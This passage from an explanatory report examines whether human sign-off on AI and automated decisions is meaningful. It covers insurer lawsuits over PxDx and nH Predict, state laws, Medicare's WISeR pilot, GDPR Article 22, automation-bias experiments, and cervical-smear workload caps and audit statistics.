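The patients lost other parts of the ruling. Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose name is on the case. The plaintiffs had no contrary evidence, so those three could not challenge the use of PxDx. Patients may find it hard even to learn whether software was involved in handling their claims.

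Another plaintiff left in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Two now remain, and only one still has a claim under California's rule. By that August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed October 29 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients and listed a trial date in November 2027. More than three years after the suit began, no court has determined what Cigna's doctors saw or how long they looked at it.

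### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth concerns patients who need nursing care after leaving hospital. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long they will need this care. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used these predictions to cut off payment. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and that the suit therefore rests on a "faulty premise".

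Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims, but their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As with a lawyer's name on a debt-collection letter, the alleged wrong is a false promise of professional review. The plaintiffs want damages for the extra premium that members paid for a service they did not get, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). Under that theory, members could receive damages even if UnitedHealth never denied their insurance claims. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that regulators have approved.

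The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code, but it must produce records on the pay and performance reviews of the medical directors and care coordinators who made recommendations. Those records may matter more than the code. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. If so, employees could formally disagree with the software but had a strong reason not to.

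The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Software could have driven the increase, but so could doctors applying a stricter policy. The often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is weaker evidence. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the claim's latest appearance to viral posts. The figure comes from the complaint and covers only denials that patients appealed, which are probably not typical of all denials.

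In February 2024, Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use software to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end care based on that prediction alone.

### What the newer state laws require

When Cigna was using PxDx, California already allowed only licensed professionals to issue denials. A 2024 law, SB 1120, specified in more detail what the professional must consider, and several states passed their own versions in 2025.

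| Law | Who decides | Individual patient | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 (in force 2025) | Only a licensed physician or other competent professional; software may not deny, delay or modify care | Reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the clinical history and individual circumstances | Regulators can inspect the software and fine health plans |
| Nebraska, LB 77 (in force 2026) | AI may not be the "sole basis" of a denial | No comparable list in the AI provision | Insurers must disclose their use of AI |
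| Arizona, HB 2175 (in force July 2026) | Medical director, using independent medical judgment | Medical director must review each denial individually | State insurance regulator |
| Texas, SB 815 (in force September 2025) | Automated systems may not make a denial, even partly | No comparable list in the AI provision | Insurance commissioner can audit the system at any time |

Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy with a nominal sign-off. An insurer could argue that once a doctor clicks "approve", the algorithm is no longer the sole basis for the denial. Arizona's law addresses this argument by forbidding the medical director to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's ban leaves room to dispute whether software that selects claims for denial has partly made the decision, though it sounds the strictest.

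California's law is the most useful to a regulator because it specifies information that the reviewer must consider. Two billing codes and a coverage policy would not seem to be enough to meet that requirement. An inspector could more easily check whether the doctor opened the clinical record than whether the doctor's judgment was independent.

None of the four laws sets a minimum review time, and none appears to require insurers to report how often their doctors reject a proposed denial. No regulator seems to have publicly penalised an insurer under the new AI provisions. That may be because insurers are complying or because regulators have not looked closely, and most of these laws are less than two years old. The laws also leave out many patients. States generally cannot regulate the health plans of employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, even if a company such as Cigna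 handles the claims, and Medicare Advantage plans mostly follow federal rules.

### Medicare pays companies to review requests

The federal government is running its own trial of AI review. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. Patients in traditional Medicare in those states need advance approval for certain services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. Six technology companies handle the requests.

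A human clinician must review every denial, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). But the AI companies can earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, which should discourage bad denials. However, an appeal is possible only after the provider has performed the service and billed for it (DLA Piper, 2026). Many patients will not risk having to pay for an operation that Medicare has declined to approve, so this penalty may seldom apply.

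Early figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians do disagree with the first result. The companies initially approved about 62% of requests, and physician review raised this to 84%, according to Washington Post figures in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Doctors reversed about 58% of the initial non-approvals, though some reversals may have come from paperwork that arrived later. The high reversal rate also suggests that the first stage was poor at identifying unnecessary care. The figures cover one state for a short period.

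Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about other problems: backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of government records that include reports of delays and harm to patients. Cohen writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued to get the records. The *Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office also found longer waits, using data from 16 hospitals in Washington State.

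WISeR reduced the use of the services it targets. A study by Neprash and Barnett in JAMA compared the six WISeR states with others over the program's first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in untargeted services. The data included patients outside Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* explains that the study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they did not get. Some doctors may have stopped asking for approval, and a clinician who reviews only denials would never see those patients' cases.

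### Europe's test for a token human

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation addresses a similar question for decisions of all kinds. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Guidelines that European regulators revised in 2018 say that human oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", so a company can't avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds could have the authority and competence but still fall short by not considering the data.

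The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to ride-hailing companies in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said employees on its risk team had investigated the drivers and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeals court disagreed and concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown how qualified the employees were, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision. In a companion case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to tell drivers more about its automated decisions.

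Uber lost largely because it could not prove that its review was real. In the American cases, patients have had to obtain millions of pages from the insurer to try to show that no real review took place. The European approach of placing the burden of proof on the company seems fairer, because the company chooses the procedure and keeps the records.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, holding that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. By the same reasoning, a prediction from a tool like nH Predict could count as the decision even if a doctor signs the letter. But Article 22 is less strict than California's law in that it allows fully automated decisions in some circumstances, such as when the person has explicitly consented, provided there are safeguards.

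Britain put a version of the test into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act generally relaxes the limits on automated decisions but keeps tighter ones for sensitive information such as health data, so the definition would still matter to a British insurer that used software to judge medical claims. The Act does not specify how much time or information a reviewer needs, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

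## How well do people catch errors in automated output?

Most of the signatories described so far had too little information, too little time or a financial reason to approve. In experiments, professionals who have time to think and gain nothing by agreeing still miss many errors. In several trials, doctors who saw wrong suggestions from AI did much worse than doctors who saw right ones. People do better when they can check the output against evidence that the AI did not write.

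### Why careful reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to defer too readily to a machine. Researchers first noticed it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. The bias may have little to do with machines as such. In one experiment cited in the review, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

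AI can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag something. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader caught 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately chose a set with many AI errors, so the drop in an ordinary clinic could be smaller.

People are also worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which university students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the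 cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. Taking a majority vote among several students increased the miss rate, because those who missed a cancerous cell tended to outvote those who spotted it. The students were not professionals and were not checking AI output, but people who review a fairly accurate AI's work are also looking for a few errors among many correct items.

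Time limits how many errors even a fully attentive reviewer can find. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average time needed to find an existing error. If k is five minutes, a reviewer finds 86% of the errors in a document after ten minutes and 63% after five. A signatory who must clear 400 documents in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and finds 21%. The five-minute figure is an assumption, and real documents vary, but the model shows how quickly a daily quota can reduce the share of errors a conscientious reviewer catches.

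Reviewers may also choose to spend less time than they have. In a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that Lijo discusses, management consultants used AI on a task it handled badly. They finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or not cared enough about an exercise to check its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which AI agents ask for permission so often that the people supervising them stop paying attention to what they are approving.

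Fluent text can also hide what is missing. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, warn that an AI-written analysis can leave out relevant evidence, and that "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead". A police officer who reads a smooth summary of a witness statement will not notice an omission unless they know what the witness said.

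Lawyers face a similar problem with invented cases, which look just like real ones on the page. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI could do the checking on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but judging from its overall score, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer who used it would still have to look up every case it flagged, and might start ignoring the warnings.

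### What happened when researchers planted errors

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

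The experiment showed that wrong suggestions can sway even experts, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in hospitals. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, which is a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

Later experiments tested whether training or experience protects people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

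The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so haste is not an obvious explanation. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which suggests that the flawed advice affected those who read it more than the averages show. The course evidently did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

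Experience made a bigger difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with a right or wrong AI estimate of the cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. The ten junior residents chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The ten advanced residents did almost equally well either way, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

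That is encouraging for rules that require an expert to sign, but the wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. The advanced residents typically gave those estimates the lowest possible confidence rating, so they probably found the errors obvious. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study had to interpret the images themselves, so a wrong suggestion could more easily seem plausible.

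AI explanations do not reliably help people catch the AI's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

### Where checking improved the result

The strongest evidence in favour of human review with AI comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, the AI-supported radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% less reading. Slightly fewer cancers surfaced between screenings in the AI-supported group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, whereas there should have been more if the radiologists had been trusting the AI too much. The trial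 did not measure deaths.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which AI advice also rarely misled pathologists. They diagnosed lung samples with and without AI, and were more accurate overall with it. They did worse with AI in only 0.6% of observations, and in 0.2% they had adopted a wrong answer from it.

Checking can work well for text too. *For the record*, a review of automated medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors checking a note they dictated know what it should contain. According to the same review, omissions are harder to find than wrong statements, and clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft.

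Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors in dermatology answer 16 questions each. For each question, the doctors then saw an AI's answer and its sources and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The sources helped doctors recognise good advice but also made bad advice more persuasive. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small but the gap is large. It matters for any rule that counts attached citations as evidence of a proper review, because a citation helps only if the reviewer can tell when it does not support the answer.

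These studies differ from Dratsch's in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. Chanda's doctors formed their own opinions first. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Forming an opinion first still seems sensible, but the order may matter less than one might expect, at least when the AI is usually right.

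Access to evidence probably matters more. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can easily check a flagged spot by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain why 50 doctors in another trial scored about the same on reasoning with GPT-4 (76%) as without it (74%), though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Feedback has better experimental support. In a second study, Epping and colleagues had 290 people label blood cells on a commercial platform. About 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Participants also labelled test images and learned whether they were right. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells in the test images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest of the work but raised more false alarms. Lower volume may have helped the Swedish radiologists, but the trial did not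 test its effect separately from the AI's.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers can also change a correct answer to a wrong one. Suppose an AI processes 1,000 items and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer fixes eight of those errors (40%) but also wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct items, which adds about ten errors. The total is then about 22, slightly more than without review.

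| AI error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Left | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 9.0 | 69.0 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 12 | 9.8 | 21.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10.0 | 13.0 |

A reviewer who fixes 40% of the AI's errors and spoils 1% of its correct items removes almost a third of the errors when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but more than doubles them when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. Review reduces the total number of errors only when the AI's error rate is above f/(c + f), where c is the share of errors the reviewer fixes and f is the share of correct items the reviewer spoils. For this reviewer, the threshold is 0.01/0.41, or about 2.4%.

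This threshold depends heavily on how carefully the reviewer makes changes. A reviewer who always checks the original record first, and so wrongly changes only 0.1% of correct items, does more good than harm as long as the AI's error rate is above about 0.25%. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If an AI error that gets through is five times as harmful as one the reviewer introduces, such as a missed cancer compared with an unnecessary second scan, the reviewer in the original example does more good than harm as long as the AI's error rate is above about 0.5%.

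However, the catch rate may not stay at 40% as the AI improves. The low-prevalence effect would lower it, and *Flow-by-Flow* cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as AI gets more accurate. In Lijo's model, even perfectly rational reviewers spend less time checking as the AI improves, so the same number of errors per 1,000 drafts gets through. They therefore catch a shrinking share of the errors, until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. If an error takes five minutes to find, ten to fix and ten hours to clean up if missed, that point comes at an error rate of 0.85%. Someone would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the AI had reached that rate.

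Studies also suggest that people can make a good AI's output worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was the stronger of the two and to worsen them when the AI was. In Chanda's study, doctors who had seen the AI's answers got 82.6% of the full set of questions right, while the AI was right on about 87% of the 192 questions for which the researchers reported its accuracy in detail.

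Most medical trials test whether AI helps a doctor. To evaluate a sign-off rule, researchers need to test whether the doctor improves on the AI. In the same trial, doctors can do better with AI than without it but no better than the AI alone.

### Does a human reviewer excuse a flawed tool?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, errors get through, and the requirement also lets an agency present an unreliable tool as safe because a person has the last word, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed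 oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

Some laws, including California's privacy regulations and Article 22 of Europe's data protection law, reward companies for adding a human reviewer. A qualified reviewer with full authority could meet both laws' tests of meaningful involvement and still miss most of the errors, because neither law requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

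The reviewer may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. A doctor who signs 400 AI drafts a day, on a schedule that someone else set, is in much this position. Sánchez points out that doctors could also be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one.

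Defenders of sign-off can reasonably argue that, besides catching errors, it gives patients a named professional who must explain the decision and can reverse it. The arithmetic of review supports this argument for appeals, because people are more likely to challenge decisions that are wrong. If 30% of 1,000 contested decisions contained errors, the reviewer in the example above would fix 120 and make only seven correct ones wrong. The patient may also bring new evidence, which should raise the catch rate.

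The argument is weaker for routine approval, where nobody has pointed to a problem. It also depends on people appealing and on somebody independent hearing them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its batch denials, and one of its own doctors rejected Nick van Terheyden's first appeal. *LAAF* notes that AI systems often lack a named person who is accountable, a record of how the output was produced and a defined route to correction. A signature supplies only the named person, who can't explain what happened without the record. *LAAF* calls it "punishment without proof" to hold them liable anyway.

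Green's objection and this reply are compatible. A regulator could require a named professional to answer for decisions and hear appeals, but refuse to count that person's approval as evidence that the tool is accurate.

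## Do volume caps, time logs and audits keep review real?

Regulators who don't want to rely on a signature alone can limit how many items one person reviews, require a record of the time spent, or have someone else re-examine a sample. American laboratories that read cervical smears have had to do all three since the early 1990s. Many airports go further and insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security officers check. These safeguards detect careless review better than they prevent it.

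### The 100-slide limit on cervical smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix. A technician called a screener searches hundreds of thousands of cells under a microscope for a handful that might indicate cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*. If the screener finds nothing abnormal, the laboratory usually reports the result without a doctor seeing the slide.

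In November 1987, Walt Bogdanich of the *Wall Street Journal* reported on cut-rate "Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. According to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. A screener who reads 200 slides in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Witnesses at congressional hearings complained of overworked and unqualified staff, and Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA).

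The resulting regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, bars anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and those 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes each. Someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. Slides from a second job count towards the total, and laboratories must not use the maximum as a performance target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener based on accuracy, and reassess it every six months. Before reporting results, the laboratory must have a qualified person re-examine at least 10% of the cases its screeners called negative.

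Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, told a federal advisory committee on behalf of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the limit of 100 slides came from expert opinion, not an experiment. It was a reasonable guess for a typical screener. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 screeners, the median time for a whole slide was close to 4.8 minutes, which works out to 100 slides in eight hours. A limit based on the slower times in the same data would be lower.

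Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a committee on cell pathology, told Paxton that workload limits were one of the main reasons quality had improved since 1988. She may be right, but the same law also required laboratories to begin re-examining negatives and testing their staff, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the cap.

A cap also doesn't stop people from signing work they haven't reviewed. In one malpractice case, described in the pathology magazine CAP Today (with invented names), every report from a laboratory carried a pathologist's signature, even if the pathologist had not looked at the slides. The laboratory's two screeners processed about 18,000 smears a year, or roughly 36 each per working day, which would have been well within the volume limit. The laboratory also re-examined at least 10% of the normal smears. The current regulation requires a supervisor to confirm abnormal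 smears, and the signature on those reports must reflect that review.

### When a computer chooses what the screener sees

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which picks out 22 small areas of each slide, called fields of view. FocalPoint, a competitor approved in 2008, picks out ten. If all of these fields look normal, the screener can call the slide negative without examining the rest. If any looks abnormal, the screener must examine the whole slide.

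The FDA initially allowed 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint, but inspectors and laboratories disagreed about how to count slides that needed both kinds of review. In 2010 the FDA assigned values for counting slides and told laboratories to keep the daily total within 100. Gutierrez later converted these values into minutes.

| What the screener examines | Counts as | Minutes implied |
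|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 |

Under this formula, a slide counts three times as much toward the daily limit if the screener decides to look at all of it. A screener who does this for 20% of slides reaches the limit after 142 slides. At 3%, which Elsheikh (2015) cites as the low end of published rates, the limit is 188. A laboratory that wants more volume therefore benefits when its screeners choose fewer slides for full review.

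Elsheikh, a pathologist at Cleveland Clinic Laboratories, describes two studies, each with three screeners who were asked to increase their speed in stages. Once they passed 100 slides a day, they spent less time on each field, examined fewer whole slides and missed more abnormalities. Six people is a small sample, but a review of other studies similarly found that above about 103 slides a day, the ThinPrep system no longer helped screeners find more high-grade lesions, the more serious precancerous changes. In most of the missed cases, at least one of the selected fields had contained abnormal cells, which the screeners were apparently going too fast to recognise.

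The American Society of Cytopathology responded in 2011 by recommending a laboratory average of no more than 70 slides a day under the FDA's formula, which equals 100 actual slides if a fifth need a full examination. The society also recommended that screeners examine the whole slide in at least 15% of cases, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher.

Newer software uses AI to choose the images. Hologic's instructions, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), count each AI-assisted review as half a slide, so a screener may complete up to 200 a day. In Hologic's trial of 1,994 slides, reviewers detected 81.5% of high-grade lesions and cancers with the system and 74.0% with a microscope alone, but they also raised more false alarms with the system.

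Hologic found almost no relationship between speed and accuracy among the trial's 12 screeners. The fastest took a median of 46 seconds per case and caught 92.3% of abnormal slides. The slowest took 148 seconds and caught 98.0%, but wrongly flagged 27% of the normal ones. This is weak evidence that rushing is safe, because it compares different people, and the fastest may have been more skilled. Elsheikh's two studies tested what happened when the same people sped up. Also, between 31% and 39% of the slides at each trial site were abnormal, which makes it easier to stay alert than in routine screening, where abnormal slides are rare.

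*Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers 512,177 cases at a Dallas laboratory that adopted Hologic's Genius system. Cases per screener rose from 74.5 to 94.7 a day, and one junior screener went from 61 to 122. Abnormal findings rose slightly, from about 4.9% of cases to 6.4%, whereas careless screening would be expected to lower the rate. However, one of the five researchers works for Hologic, and the researchers did not check the findings against biopsies, so some of the extra abnormal results may have been false alarms.

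State limits can be stricter than the federal one. California's was 80 slides a day in 2010. In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health proposed, in *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), raising its limit for cervical slides from 80 to 100 per eight hours of actual examination. A screener who spends six and a half hours a day at the microscope could then examine 81 slides instead of 65.

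### How laboratories get around the cap

Moriarty had heard rumours of managers telling screeners to finish 200 computer-assisted slides before they could go home, which would turn the maximum into a quota. Elsheikh writes that some laboratories avoid the banned word "target" and set individual productivity "expectations" instead. Personal limits also seem to vary little. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had theirs set at the legal maximum. Unless almost all screeners are equally good, supervisors are not using the accuracy data as the regulation intended.

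Gutierrez suggested having the imaging software calculate each screener's personal weight for each type of review from their recent speed. This would account for differences in natural pace, but it could also reward rushing, because a screener who sped up would appear to need less time per slide and could then take on more. His proposal kept the weights within a range taken from the timing study, which would limit the problem but not remove it.

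### What a time log can prove

The cap on slides depends on an accurate record of hours. At 46 seconds each, a screener could finish 200 AI-assisted cases in about two and a half hours. The limit allows only about 64 in that time, but the work would look legal if the screener logged eight hours. The regulation therefore requires laboratories to record both the number of slides and the hours each person spent examining them.

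In June 2024 inspectors cited a laboratory that had no written procedure for keeping these records or for reducing the limit on shorter days, according to a *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024). Bredt told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch its own screener going too fast. He found the violations himself with a calculator, and they came "as a complete surprise" to the staff. After such a violation, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide the person examined that day.

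Automatic software records are more useful than hours that people write down. A log used as evidence against Ralph Gulko, a debt-collection lawyer, showed that he had Daniel Bock's file open for four seconds. Image logs showed that Rajashakher Reddy had signed tens of thousands of radiology reports without viewing the scans. These logs were convincing partly because nobody had designed them to impress a court. The CFPB has since required some collection firms to keep electronic records of their review.

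Time logs are better evidence that a review was too short than that it was thorough. Four seconds is not enough time to read a credit-card agreement, but a file that was open for ten minutes may have been behind another window for nine of them. A requirement to open particular documents is slightly harder to fake, though a signatory can still click through them without reading.

Regulators can learn more from the pattern of review times than from any minimum time. Someone who reads the files will normally take longer over complicated ones, so a signatory who spends almost the same time on a two-page file as on a 60-page file deserves a closer look. This check works best if the signatory doesn't know which pattern the regulator is looking for, and if the company can't replace the log, as Reddy tried to do.

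### How many items an audit has to check

An audit sample is a set of finished items that someone re-examines independently. Suppose a share p of all items contains an error. A randomly chosen item is then sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of items contain an error, a sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. An auditor who checks 50 items and finds no errors therefore has little evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

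The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate after a clean audit. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, which is about 3/n when p is small. After 300 clean items, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but after 50, only that it is below about 6%. A scheme that loosens review in stages, as Utah's does for AI prescriptions, therefore needs enough cases at each stage for a good record to be evidence of a low error rate.

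These figures assume the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only a share c of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − cp)^n, and the upper limit after a clean sample rises to 3/(cn).

| Share of errors the auditor catches | Chance of finding one in 50 items | Chance of finding one in 300 items | Upper limit after 300 apparently clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | 95% | 1.0% |
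| 70% | 30% | 88% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 18% | 70% | 2.5% |

The first two columns of results assume a true error rate of 1%. At that rate, an auditor who catches 40% of errors would need to check about 750 items, not 300, to have a 95% chance of finding one. Auditors who see only the summary that the signatory saw may catch none of the errors that matter, such as a missing contract. At the Dallas laboratory, experienced screeners re-examine the whole glass slide under a microscope instead of looking again at the images the AI selected.

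The precision of an audit hardly depends on the total number of cases if that number is much larger than the sample. California inspectors re-examined a random sample of 1,103 smears from Central Pathology, a laboratory that, together with an affiliate, had screened millions over five years. The laboratory had misdiagnosed 21% of the sample, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Offers to Pay for Reanalysis of Pap Smears*, so the true rate was very probably between 19% and 24%. The laboratory closed under pressure from the state, and its affiliate wrote to nearly 15,000 doctors to offer rescreening.

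CLIA's 10% rule is better at measuring screeners than at protecting individual patients, because 90% of negative slides are reported without a second look. If a screener calls 90 slides negative each day, about nine are re-examined, or 45 a week. If 1% of the negatives are wrong, a week's sample has only a 36% chance of including an error. Over six months the sample grows to about 1,100 and should include about 11 errors, which is enough to compare one screener with another.

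The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring laboratories to include patients at higher risk of cervical cancer in the review. In September 1995 the FDA also approved a machine called AutoPap, whose software chooses the slides for review in place of random selection (In Vivo, 1996). Choosing suspicious cases should catch more errors for the same effort, but the results no longer give a fair estimate of the overall error rate, so a good audit also needs some random cases.

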